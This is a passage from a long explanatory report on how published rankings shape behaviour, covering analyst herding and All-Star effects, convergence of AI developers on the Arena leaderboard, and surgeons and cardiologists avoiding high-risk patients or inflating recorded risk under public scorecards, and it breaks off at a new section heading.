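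The weakest part of the study is its estimate of who is losing, since accuracy seems to have little effect on either the All-Star vote or analysts' pay. Yin and Zhang reply that accuracy only has to improve an analyst's chances somewhat. When they used a smaller sample and a broader measure of performance that included stock picking, the gaps in odds rose to 44% in the industry contest and 62% among colleagues. But the effect among colleagues disappeared when they measured each forecast's distance from the consensus instead of sorting forecasts into bold and not bold.

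### The effect of seeing one's rank

Experiments can separate the effect of seeing a rank from the effect of being paid for it. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the first, 252 professionals divided money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight rounds. One group was paid according to final wealth. A second group was paid the same way but could also see their anonymous rank among their peers. A third group was paid according to rank.

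Professionals who were behind took significantly more risk when they could see their rank, even though the ranking was anonymous and didn't affect their pay. Tying pay to rank added little to this effect. Students who were behind took more risk only when rank affected their pay. Among professionals, the effect was similar for men and women, and it didn't depend on whether the task was presented as investing or as an abstract lottery.

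These participants were choosing investments rather than making forecasts, and the money at stake was theirs, so the result may not fully apply to an analyst whose clients lose money when a forecast is wrong. Still, it suggests that removing the prize money from a forecasting contest may not be enough to stop people who are behind from gambling, at least among professionals used to competing.

### Analysts who win

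Winning a title can also make analysts bolder. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) compared analysts who finished third in their industry in the Institutional Investor poll, and so became All-Stars, with those who finished fourth and did not. It used scores from 849 industry polls between 2001 and 2014. Third-place analysts averaged 11.8 points and fourth-place analysts 9.9, and the study concentrated on pairs with even closer scores. Analysts didn't know their scores or the cutoff in advance, so they could not aim to finish just above it. In the year before the vote, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly in optimism, accuracy, boldness or frequency.

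After the vote, the new All-Stars' forecasts were about $0.17 a share more optimistic relative to actual earnings than those of fourth-place analysts covering the same company in the same year. The All-Stars' errors were about $0.11 larger, and their forecasts were further from the consensus. When they revised a forecast, the share price moved more than it did for a similar revision by an analyst who had narrowly missed All-Star status.

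Optimistic forecasts tend to benefit an analyst's employer by generating more trades, since any client can buy a stock but many can sell only shares they already own. Optimism can also benefit the analyst. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a favorable job move, even after allowing for accuracy. But too much optimism damages an analyst's reputation with clients, which usually restrains it. Jung and colleagues think the title gives analysts enough reputation to risk some of it on optimistic forecasts. In support, they found that the shift toward optimism was larger among winners who had also been All-Stars in the previous three years.

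A 2014 laboratory experiment by Oege Dijk and others, which Jung and colleagues describe, found the opposite tendency in people who were ahead. People with above-average ranks tended to choose assets with a small chance of a large loss, and those with below-average ranks chose assets with a small chance of a large gain. Jung and colleagues interpret the leaders' choice as playing safe to stay near the top. One likely reason for the difference is that the laboratory contest was still running, whereas the All-Stars had already won and could use the title for a year.

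The finding on optimism is more secure than those on boldness and accuracy. Even in the 2019 paper, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only two of the four main comparisons of the groups, though the difference in boldness was significant in all four. The summary of a later version by Lü, Xuan and colleagues (2021), also called *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?*, no longer mentions either difference. Nor does the abstract of the published article by Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), which reports that winners became more optimistic in both forecasts and recommendations, moved prices more, got higher priority during companies' earnings calls and had better careers. The article may still include the results on boldness and lower accuracy, but they are no longer presented as main findings.

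Part of the winners' greater influence may come from the title alone. In *The Shine of Star*, Chen and Lu studied another award with a cutoff. They found that, right after the ceremony, investors reacted positively to stocks that winners had already recommended and negatively to those recommended by finalists who narrowly missed, even though the winners had made no new forecasts. Studies like these measure how winning affects an analyst, which may differ from the effect of competing for the title.

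### Whether AI leaderboards make developers alike

AI developers can't herd the way analysts do, because a leaderboard scores their models' abilities, not the developers' stated beliefs. Competition could still make their models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes monoculture, in which models have the same strengths and weaknesses, from similarity in overall performance.

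In their model, each developer divides its effort among skills such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is

(weighted average chance of beating a rival) − (cost of effort),

where the weights reflect how much each skill counts in the evaluation. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn effort into skill. If they are all equally efficient at everything, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths.

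Differences in efficiency can lead developers to focus on different skills. In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is four times as efficient as the other at one of them. In equilibrium, each works only on its better skill. At that point, a little more effort on the better skill brings a gain just large enough to justify it, while the same effort on the weaker skill would bring half that gain.

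But a shared evaluation can also lead very different developers to build similar models. In another example, one skill has 65% of the weight and the other 35%. Both developers work to improve the more heavily weighted skill, though each has to do it through different activities, and their models end up with almost identical profiles.

Raman and colleagues also show that overall performance eventually converges if further effort brings smaller and smaller gains and developers keep making enough progress where they are behind. The result assumes that a developer far behind can still improve quickly, which may not hold for one that lacks money or computing power.

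To see what has happened in practice, they used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organizations. They focused on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They adjusted the ratings of each developer's best model for its overall strength and for each category's typical rating, which showed where the developer was unusually strong or weak for its level.

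Overall, these profiles were no more alike than if the researchers had shuffled strengths at random among developers, although some developers had similar profiles. Google and Meta, for example, tended to be stronger in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always weaker in the English category than its overall level would predict. Coin flips would produce almost no streaks that long, but a developer's top model can stay the same for more than one quarter, which makes streaks more likely. The profiles became more distinct at first and then less distinct.

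Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its new model tended to improve about 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Luck evening out could explain some of this, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

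This is compatible with developers having lasting strengths. The calculation accounts for each developer's average progress in each category, so it mostly shows that developers recover when they have fallen further behind than usual. A developer can do that and still be better at writing than at coding.

The top of Arena's leaderboard has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's gap to the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its gap to the 50th by 66%. A longer list of models would bring the 50th closer to the top even if no developer caught up, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times what it had been. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes between the two.

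Customers of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, also spread their use across more developers as the leading models became closer in performance. Raman and colleagues found that a measure of how many developers share its traffic, which gives more weight to heavily used developers, rose to 2.7 times its January 2025 level by August 2026.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows Arena caused developers to converge. Developers learn from each other's research and sell to many of the same customers, so they might have caught up with one another without a public ranking. One of the study's results supports this possibility. Developers made more progress where they were weak, but not where a rival was unusually strong, and a company would have reason to fix its model's weaknesses even without a public leaderboard.

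### What favors herding and what favors boldness

Fear of losing their jobs encourages analysts to herd only up to a point. Clarke and Subramanian, in *Dynamic forecasting behavior by analysts* (2006), find that analysts who have done much worse or much better than their peers make bolder forecasts than those in the middle. Those who have done much worse may lose their jobs anyway, so they have little to lose by being bold, and those who have done much better can survive a mistake. Herding is most attractive to people who have a position worth protecting but don't yet feel secure in it. Analysts who have just changed jobs may be in this situation. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that they herd strongly, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy.

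A bold forecast hurts a forecaster less if they are willing to back down. Beshears and Milkman found that the more extreme, wrong and stubborn analysts were, the less likely they were to make the All-America list, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). A large prize makes boldness more attractive, especially to people who are behind with little time left.

For AI developers, the balance between herding and standing out depends more on how the leaderboard weights skills and how much developers' strengths differ. In Raman and colleagues' model, giving one skill more weight increases every developer's gain from improving it. Developers with a large enough advantage in another skill may still specialize, but those with similar abilities will tend to build similar models.

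## Do surgeon scorecards make surgeons avoid high-risk patients?

Surgeons can lower their published death rates by declining to operate on patients who seem likely to die, though not by reporting a different number. Risk adjustment removes this incentive only if it accurately accounts for the added risk of hard cases.

### When refusing patients improves the score

Suppose a surgeon of average skill has 100 patients: 90 with a 1% risk of dying and 10 with a 15% risk. On average, 2.4 will die, 0.9 from the first group and 1.5 from the second. The surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths depends on the risk that the state's model assigns to the ten high-risk patients.

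| Surgeon's choice | Model's risk for each hard case | Average deaths | Expected deaths under the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on all 100 | 10% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| Operates on all 100 | 15% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Operates on all 100 | 20% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| Refuses the ten hard cases | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

If the model sets ten patients' risk of death too low, at 10%, the surgeon can lower the ratio from 1.26 to 1.00 by turning them away. With a statewide death rate of 3%, the surgeon's published rate would fall from 3.8% to 3.0% without any change in skill. If the model sets their risk too high, at 20%, turning them away would raise the surgeon's published rate.

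The British study *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* describes the same problem in angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked heart artery from the inside, usually with a balloon. If the risk model understates the risk of hard cases, cardiologists who take them on may wrongly appear to underperform. The study also reports that EuroSCORE II, a widely used risk model, predicted deaths poorly in emergency operations when British heart surgeons tested it.

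Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why doctors might avoid sick patients. Doctors know things that the records leave out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Weaker surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy patients hides the difference in skill. And surgeons may fear bad luck more than they value good luck, so they may avoid patients with unpredictable outcomes even if the risk-adjustment model is right on average.

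New York's early risk model seems to have been about right on average. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes an analysis of 44,918 bypass patients from 1990 to 1992. Among the 3,281 with a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, 15.9% died, compared with 2.0% of the rest. After risk adjustment, the two rates were almost equal, at 2.94% and 3.02%. In a later national study of 494,955 bypass patients, the fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 20% fewer deaths than expected, either because the model overstated the risk or because those hospitals were better.

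These results should reassure surgeons about high-risk patients in general, but not about a patient who looks sicker in person than in the records. The results also cover only people who had surgery. If surgeons were already turning away patients who looked sicker than their records suggested, the patients they did operate on would be healthier than their records suggested, and the model would seem more favorable to surgeons than it was.

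### What doctors say they do

Many surgeons say that published death rates have made them less willing to operate on the sickest patients. Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons three years after the state began publishing surgeons' death rates. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Across both groups, 79% called inadequate risk adjustment an important weakness of the reports.

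*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack et al., 1999) surveyed all 150 heart surgeons in New York State, and 104 replied. Of those, 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed, so about a third or more must have reported both a refusal and no change.

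The survey also found that high-risk bypass patients were more likely to go without surgery than patients with a tear in the main artery near the heart, for whom New York published no results. This fits with surgeons avoiding high-risk patients because of the reports. But such a tear usually kills quickly without surgery, while bypass patients often have other options, so surgeons might have refused bypass patients more often than patients with a tear even without the reports.

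These answers make it hard to tell how many patients went without treatment. The 62% comes to about 64 surgeons. If each refused one patient, the total would be small next to the roughly 1,400 high-risk bypasses performed in New York each year, but five refusals each would total 320. The 1,400 estimate assumes that high-risk patients were as common as earlier in the decade. Some of the refused patients will also have found another surgeon.

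Cardiologists who perform angioplasty gave similar answers. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) describes a survey answered by 120 of the 186 cardiologists in New York's angioplasty report. Almost 80% agreed that publication influenced whether they intervened in critically ill patients with high expected death rates. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a later survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, in which almost two-thirds admitted avoiding angioplasty at least twice because a bad outcome might hurt their published results.

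British surgeons report avoidance too, though less often. In a survey of 115 specialists by the surgeon Samer Nashef, 30% said they had recommended non-surgical treatment to avoid a poor mortality rating (Knapton, 2016, *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*). Most respondents to a survey of 257 trainees opposed publishing surgeons' death rates, citing risk aversion among other concerns, but only 17% of the trainees responded (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021, *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*). Doctors who dislike the reports may be more likely to answer such surveys, and they have a reason to emphasize the harm.

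### What bypass records show

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records, which cover most older Americans, to test whether bypass surgery went to healthier patients after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing scorecards. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using nearly 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients. The heart attack patients served as a check because a heart attack usually puts people in the hospital whether or not a surgeon wants to treat them, so the scorecards shouldn't change who is in that group.

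Dranove and colleagues measured how ill Medicare patients were by their hospital bills in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, these bills fell by 7.0% for bypass patients in the two reporting states and rose by 0.1% for those in all other states. For heart attack patients, they rose by similar amounts, 8.5% in the reporting states and 9.4% elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the reports reduced the average severity of bypass patients' illness by 3.7% to 5.3%.

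The average severity of bypass patients' illness can fall even if surgeons refuse no one. If 20 of 100 bypass patients are very sick and surgeons add five healthy ones, the share of very sick patients falls from 20% to 19%. The reports had a similar effect. They raised the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. The rate for sicker patients hardly changed in the main analysis, though it fell by about one percentage point when the comparison was limited to three neighboring states.

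But the sicker patients did worse. Their angioplasty rate fell by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%, and they were treated later. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points more than those of healthier patients. Deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good in the short run, but caution that the data cover at most the first four years.

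The weakest part of the study is that it measures illness by past hospital bills. These don't show how badly damaged someone's heart is, and about 70% of the heart attack patients had none. The study could therefore count a person with a severe first heart attack as healthy and someone previously hospitalized for a broken hip as sick.

*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes another much-cited study, in which Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues counted New Yorkers who went to the Cleveland Clinic, in Ohio, for a bypass. The number rose from about 61 a year in 1980–1988 to 96 a year in 1989–1993, and these patients were sicker than those from other places. But New York published nothing until 1990, and the 482 patients in the later period were only 0.65% of New Yorkers who had the operation. Eric Peterson and colleagues found that among older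 New Yorkers having a bypass, the share who left the state fell from between 12.5% and 14.3% before the reports to 11.3% in 1992, so the rise at one famous clinic doesn't show that more patients were leaving overall.

Peterson and colleagues also found that the share of New York heart attack patients aged 65 to 70 who had a bypass rose from 3.4% to 8.4% between 1987 and 1992, much as it did nationally. Edward Hannan and colleagues, who worked on the state's reporting system, found that the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% grew by 73% from 1990 to 1992, while the number of low-risk patients grew by 11%. This is weaker evidence against avoidance than it looks, because New York hospitals were recording more risk factors at about the same time, which could push patients above 7.5% without any change in who had surgery. Age is harder to exaggerate, and the share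 of New York's Medicare bypass patients who were over 80 rose from 7% to 11% between 1987 and 1992.

### Refused by one surgeon, treated by another

When one surgeon refuses a patient, the patient may end up with a better surgeon. In 1913 Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for doctors to publish their results, worried that too much attention to death rates would discourage "desperate operations". He thought highly skilled surgeons with secure reputations should perform them.

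*Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* (2008) summarizes a study by Laurent Glance and colleagues of 57,150 patients treated by 189 New York surgeons at 33 hospitals between 1997 and 1999. The sickest patients tended to have slightly better surgeons, even within the same hospital. For every 10-point increase in a patient's risk of dying, the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio was 0.034 lower.

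Glance and colleagues found that surgeons with sicker patients tended to have lower ratios of actual to expected deaths. This is evidence that good surgeons weren't avoiding high-risk patients, but it can't show how many people had no operation at all. Differences in record-keeping could also contribute to the pattern, because a surgeon who records more risk factors will seem to have both sicker patients and a lower ratio.

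Hospitals that the state publicly identifies as having high death rates should have the strongest reason to avoid sicker patients, but *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found no sign that they did so in New York. In the first year after being named, these hospitals lost about five bypass patients a month, roughly 10% of an average hospital's total, but the loss was entirely among lower-risk patients. In California, however, hospitals with high death rates began operating on healthier patients after the state published its reports. Their patients' average predicted risk fell by about a quarter, according to a study by Patrick Romano and colleagues that Shahian and colleagues describe. The hospitals may have refused sicker patients, or cardiologists may have sent those patients elsewhere.

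Access may also have been unequal. Rachel Werner and colleagues found that after New York released its reports, the gap between white and Black patients' use of bypass surgery widened by 2 percentage points relative to other states, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points. Surgeons may have assumed that Black and Hispanic patients faced risks the model missed, but we can't determine their reasons from these figures.

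### Angioplasty after a heart attack

The evidence of avoidance is stronger for angioplasty than for bypass surgery. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a patient whom one surgeon refuses often has time to find another, but a patient having a heart attack may not. The decision whether to treat is hardest in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can't pump enough blood to keep the organs working. These patients often die even with treatment, but restoring blood flow early gives them their best chance of survival.

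Researchers can also count all heart attack patients, including those who don't get angioplasty. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) summarizes a study by Karen Joynt and colleagues of about 98,000 Medicare patients hospitalized with heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. In New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty results, 37.7% of patients received angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that didn't publish them. Among patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the rates were 41.5% and 46.7%.

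States differ in many ways besides their reports, so the change in Massachusetts is more informative. Before the state began publishing, 40.6% of its heart attack patients had angioplasty, close to the 41.8% in the comparison states. Afterwards, the rate rose only slightly in Massachusetts, to 41.1%, but reached 45.6% in the comparison states.

*Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015) covers 84,121 heart attack patients of all ages from 2005 to 2011 and reports a larger effect in the sickest. For patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the odds of angioplasty were 42% lower in New York and Massachusetts, which published outcomes, than in six nearby states that did not. If half of such patients had the procedure in the six states, about 37% would have it in New York and Massachusetts.

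Patients who had angioplasty in the reporting states had 29% lower odds of dying in the hospital than those who had it elsewhere, while patients who didn't have it had 30% higher odds. Selection alone could produce both differences, because withholding angioplasty from the sickest patients makes the treated group healthier and the untreated group sicker, even if no one's outcome changes. But selection can't explain why heart attack patients as a whole had 21% higher odds of dying in the reporting states. Joynt and colleagues found no such difference in overall deaths, so the evidence that doctors withheld angioplasty is stronger than the evidence that doing so increased deaths.

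Studies that include only treated patients have produced conflicting evidence on whether public reporting makes doctors avoid high-risk patients. In a national registry of 1.34 million angioplasties from 2009 to 2011, the average predicted death rate was 1.37% in states that published results and 1.39% in other states. But Mauro Moscucci and colleagues had earlier found that patients in shock made up only 0.38% of angioplasties in New York, compared with 2.56% at eight centers in Michigan, where results weren't published. New York's stricter definition of shock could explain some of that gap. In Massachusetts, the average predicted risk of angioplasty patients fell by 37% in the years after reporting began. Shahian and colleagues, who describe all three studies, point out that records of treated patients can't show what happened to patients whom doctors turned away.

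### Surgeon-level reporting in Britain

Britain has published results for named heart surgeons for about two decades, following an inquiry into children's deaths after heart surgery in Bristol. A 2003 national report showed only whether each surgeon met a standard, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. The Guardian then obtained and published death rates for surgeons' patients, using freedom of information requests.

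The records don't show British surgeons avoiding high-risk patients in response to scorecards. Shahian and colleagues describe a study by Ben Bridgewater and colleagues of 25,730 bypass patients in northwest England between 1997 and 2005. The share of high-risk patients rose from 15.4% before scorecards were published to 18.2% afterwards, and the average predicted death rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5% over the whole period.

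Kelham and colleagues report similar results for angioplasty, based on over 120,000 London patients treated between 2005 and 2015. Publication of individual British cardiologists' results began in 2012, and the patients treated were getting older and sicker and were more likely to be in shock. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in Britain's public health service may feel less pressure than American doctors, whose patients may have more choice of doctor. They add that differences in method could also explain the contrast. Their study followed only treated patients, while the American studies by Joynt, Waldo and their colleagues also counted untreated ones. Doctors could be refusing many sick patients even as the sick make up a rising share of those treated, if the number of sick patients who could benefit from treatment is rising even faster.

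*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), calls risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence of public reporting. Its evidence for this comes mainly from surveys of surgeons and comparisons of American states. Shahian and colleagues conclude that the records show compelling evidence of avoidance in angioplasty but not in heart surgery.

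### Refusals that spare patients a futile procedure

Not every refusal harms the patient. Someone whose heart has stopped may survive with severe brain damage, and opening the artery with angioplasty may not help them. Doctors often can't tell how severe the damage is when they have to decide whether to do the procedure. A doctor who thinks harder about the risk may also spare a dying person and their family the ordeal of a procedure that has almost no chance of success.

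The American College of Cardiology gives this as one possible reason why Joynt and colleagues found less angioplasty but no more deaths. It also notes that bypass surgery increased as angioplasty declined, so some patients may have had bypass surgery instead, which perhaps suited them better. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from harmful avoidance just by counting refusals. They need to know what happened to the patients whom doctors turned away, including whether they survived and their quality of life afterwards.

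### Recording more risk factors

Surgeons can also improve their scores by making the patients they do accept look sicker on paper. Suppose a surgeon has 200 patients, with 5 actual deaths and 4 expected ones, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.25. If the surgeon records lung disease in 20 more patients and this adds 2 percentage points to each one's predicted risk, expected deaths rise to 4.4 and the ratio falls to 1.14.

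Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that recorded risk factors among New York's bypass patients had risen sharply during the first years of data collection. Shahian and colleagues give these figures from their study:

| Condition | Share of patients in 1989 | Share in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
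| Unstable angina (worsening or unpredictable chest pain) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Kidney failure is unlikely to have become seven times as common in two years. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were exaggerating. Mark Chassin and colleagues, including officials responsible for the reports, replied that the state had changed its definitions and that hospitals had recorded too few conditions in 1989, before anyone corrected them. They said the figures leveled off afterwards.

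Both explanations predict a rise, so a rise alone can't distinguish them. A jump at every hospital just after a change in definitions points to better record-keeping, while a jump concentrated among surgeons with poor scores would be more suspicious. If patients newly recorded as having a condition die much less often than patients with that condition used to, hospitals are probably labeling milder cases. That could still be an honest result of a broader definition, so the best test is to have outside doctors check the medical charts.

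A false entry may be a mistake rather than gaming. In the survey by Burack and colleagues, 45% of New York's heart surgeons picked the wrong definition of chronic lung disease. But 40% named gaming of risk factors as the part of the system that most needed improvement, and auditors have found more serious problems. Hannan and colleagues found hospitals that had left out patients who died.

Exaggerating how ill patients are helps a surgeon only if other surgeons exaggerate less. New York regularly re-estimates its risk model, so if everyone records lung disease in patients who barely have it, the model will add less risk for that diagnosis. It will then understate the risk of patients who really are very ill. This hurts the surgeons who treat those patients and can give them a reason to refuse hard cases.

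### Excluding patients in shock

In 2006, New York stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock in its published angioplasty results. According to state data that Shahian and colleagues cite, the number of these patients who had angioplasty rose from 83 in 2005 to an average of 139 a year over the next three years, and reached 236 in 2013. The death rate among those treated rose from 34% to between 45% and 50%, which suggests that doctors had become willing to treat sicker patients.

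James McCabe and colleagues compared all patients in shock after a heart attack, treated or not, in New York and four other states. The share of New York patients who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% in 2002–2005 to 39.7% in 2006–2012. After adjustment, the rate rose 28% in New York and 9% in the other states, though New York's remained lower throughout. The share of New York's shock patients who died in the hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, a larger drop than in the other states.

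The death rate fell by 11.6 percentage points while the angioplasty rate rose by 9.2, so the additional procedures can't explain the whole fall, even if every one of them saved a life. Other care probably improved. Hospitals may also have begun diagnosing shock in milder cases, which they had more reason to do once a diagnosis of shock could keep a death out of the published results.

Another study casts some doubt on how much the exclusion achieved. Sripal Bangalore and colleagues found that after the change, the odds of a shock patient receiving angioplasty rose by 50% in New York but by 93% in Michigan, which had no public reports. McCabe and colleagues' results still suggest that the exclusion increased treatment, but the estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison states.

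Excluding shock patients may have worked mostly by reassuring doctors. The exclusion removed only 0.25% of angioplasties in its first three years. Hannan and colleagues compared results with and without shock cases and found that hospitals and doctors often had lower ratios of actual to expected deaths for shock patients than for others, so excluding them could worsen a good doctor's score. Surveys suggest that many cardiologists believed treating shock patients would hurt their scores, and cardiologists decide which patients to treat based on the effect they expect.

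Exclusions also remove a large share of the deaths, which makes the remaining differences between doctors harder to detect. Among New York angioplasty patients in 2011 who were stable and hadn't had a heart attack in the previous day, only 0.65% died. At that rate, a cardiologist with 200 such patients would have 1.3 deaths on average, so one death more or less would change the ratio of actual to expected deaths by about 0.8.

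Doctors may also try to exclude too many patients from their scores. In 2009 Massachusetts began letting hospitals request exclusions for patients of exceptionally high risk, and a committee of experts reviewed each request. The committee accepted only 7 of 26 that year, and 18% of those submitted in a later report. Some of the rejected requests may have been attempts to game the scores and others honest misunderstandings, but without the committee all of them would have improved someone's score.

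### Crediting or counting the hardest cases

Massachusetts had earlier tried giving doctors more credit for treating the sickest patients instead of excluding those patients from the results. After the state began publishing results, the share of angioplasties performed on patients in shock fell from 2.28% in 2003 to 1.29% in 2005. In late 2005, the state added a "compassionate use" category to its risk model for patients who arrived in a coma, needed a machine to support their circulation or were receiving CPR when the procedure began.

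Of 5,588 patients who were in shock or having the most severe type of heart attack, only 96 met the new category's definition, but they made up more than a fifth of the group's deaths. About 70% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the others. By 2007 the share of angioplasty patients in shock had recovered to 1.7%, but this before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the recovery was due to the new category.

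Dranove and colleagues favor publishing results for everyone with a disease instead of everyone who has a procedure. In the example of the surgeon with 100 patients, the ten hard cases would stay in the hospital's results even if the surgeon refused them, so their deaths would still count. Hospitals would benefit from refusing surgery only if the patient would do at least as well without it. This approach suits heart attacks, which have a clear diagnosis and few treatments, but for many other diseases nobody collects detailed records on untreated patients.

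Publishing results only for whole hospitals would reduce the pressure on individual doctors. One extra death changes the rate by a full percentage point for a surgeon with 100 patients, but by only a tenth of a point for a hospital with 1,000. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, a professional body that runs a voluntary national reporting program, rates hospitals and surgical groups this way, while New York, Pennsylvania and Britain have also published results for individual surgeons. But patients then couldn't tell a weak surgeon from a strong one in the same hospital if they saw only the hospital's results.

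Shahian et al. also suggest that doctors review the cases of patients their colleagues have turned away, and that teams decide together on the riskiest cases. A team can push a cautious surgeon to offer an operation that would help. But its other members may recommend surgery too readily, because a death would count against only the surgeon who operated.

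## Choosing what to be scored on: coverage, skipped questions and abstention

A surgeon can refuse a patient, an analyst can drop a company, a forecaster can skip a question, and a language model can answer "I don't know". Whether this improves their position in a ranking depends mostly on how the ranking treats what they leave out. Some rankings reward them for avoiding hard questions, while others reward them for guessing when they don't know the answer.

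### Analysts who keep away from stars

Contestants may give up or leave if someone much stronger enters. Each company is a small contest among analysts, because clients with a question about it tend to call the best analyst who covers it. Luo, Yin and Zhang (2020), in *The disincentive effect of stars*, find that analysts without a place on the All-America list avoid companies covered by listed analysts, or "stars". An earlier version by Yin, *明星分析师的负面外部效应* ("The negative external effects of star analysts"), uses 39,047 yearly observations of companies from 1993 to 2010 and counts the list's runners-up as stars. The average company had 8.6 analysts, of whom 0.7 were stars.

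| Number of stars covering the company | Average change in other analysts | Difference from companies with no change in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | −0.85 | −1.07 |
| Stayed the same | +0.22 | – |
| Fell | +1.16 | +0.94 |

These averages overstate how many analysts moved. If an analyst who already covers a company wins a place on the list, the company gains a star and loses a non-star, even though no analyst has started or stopped covering it. Yin corrected for this in a second test of the odds that non-star coverage would rise. Before the correction, the odds were 58% lower for companies that gained a star and 125% higher for companies that lost one. After it, they were 50% lower and 111% higher, so relabeling explains only a small part of the pattern.

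Analysts may also leave because there is less business for them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Clients want a limited amount of research on one company, and a newly arrived star may take most of the trades. Yin's best test uses 119 cases in which a star stopped forecasting for reasons unrelated to the company, such as retirement, sudden death or a new career. Non-star coverage was more likely to rise after these departures too. (Yin puts the odds 17% higher, but the coefficient printed beside that figure implies 68%.) But other analysts may have started covering the company because it had lost coverage, rather than because a rival had gone, and the star's employer may have given the company to a less famous colleague. Yin says the study can't settle whether stars cause other analysts to leave.

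Analysts' own accounts are mixed. Yin notes that analysts surveyed by Brown and colleagues didn't rate competition as a main influence on which companies they cover. Many did say that other analysts' coverage of a company was very important, but that coverage could attract them as easily as deter them.

Analysts who avoid competing with stars seem more likely to become stars themselves. Yin counted analysts as avoiding competition if they dropped a company when its star coverage rose, or took one on when its star coverage fell. Analysts who always did this had 98% higher odds of becoming stars the next year than those who never did, after adjustment for accuracy, employer size and several other traits. For example, if 2% of those who never did it became stars, about 4% of those who always did would. But an analyst who takes over a retiring star's companies also counts as avoiding competition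 and may inherit the star's clients, which could explain at least part of the link.

The list itself may not matter much here. Yin repeated the analysis with the most accurate tenth of analysts in place of the listed stars and found a similar pattern. Analysts may simply avoid strong rivals, whether or not a magazine has named them. (Relabeling is probably a bigger problem in this version, since membership of the most accurate tenth can change a lot from year to year.)

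The harm to investors looks small. Under some rough assumptions, Yin estimates that avoidance cancels about 14% of the improvement an extra star brings to the consensus forecast. The published abstract doesn't mention this result. The analysts who leave also take their work to other companies, which may need it more.

A change in what a ranking measures can also change which companies analysts cover. Kim, Ryu and Yu (2024), in *Do changes in star selection criteria affect analyst behaviour?*, studied a reform that gave quantitative standards more weight in choosing star analysts. Afterwards, analysts tended to cover smaller, less profitable and slower-growing companies. Analysts can also neglect companies they still cover. Harford, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Analyst Effort Allocation and Firms’ Information Environment*, find that analysts put more effort into the companies that matter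 most for their careers.

### Forecasts that analysts don't publish

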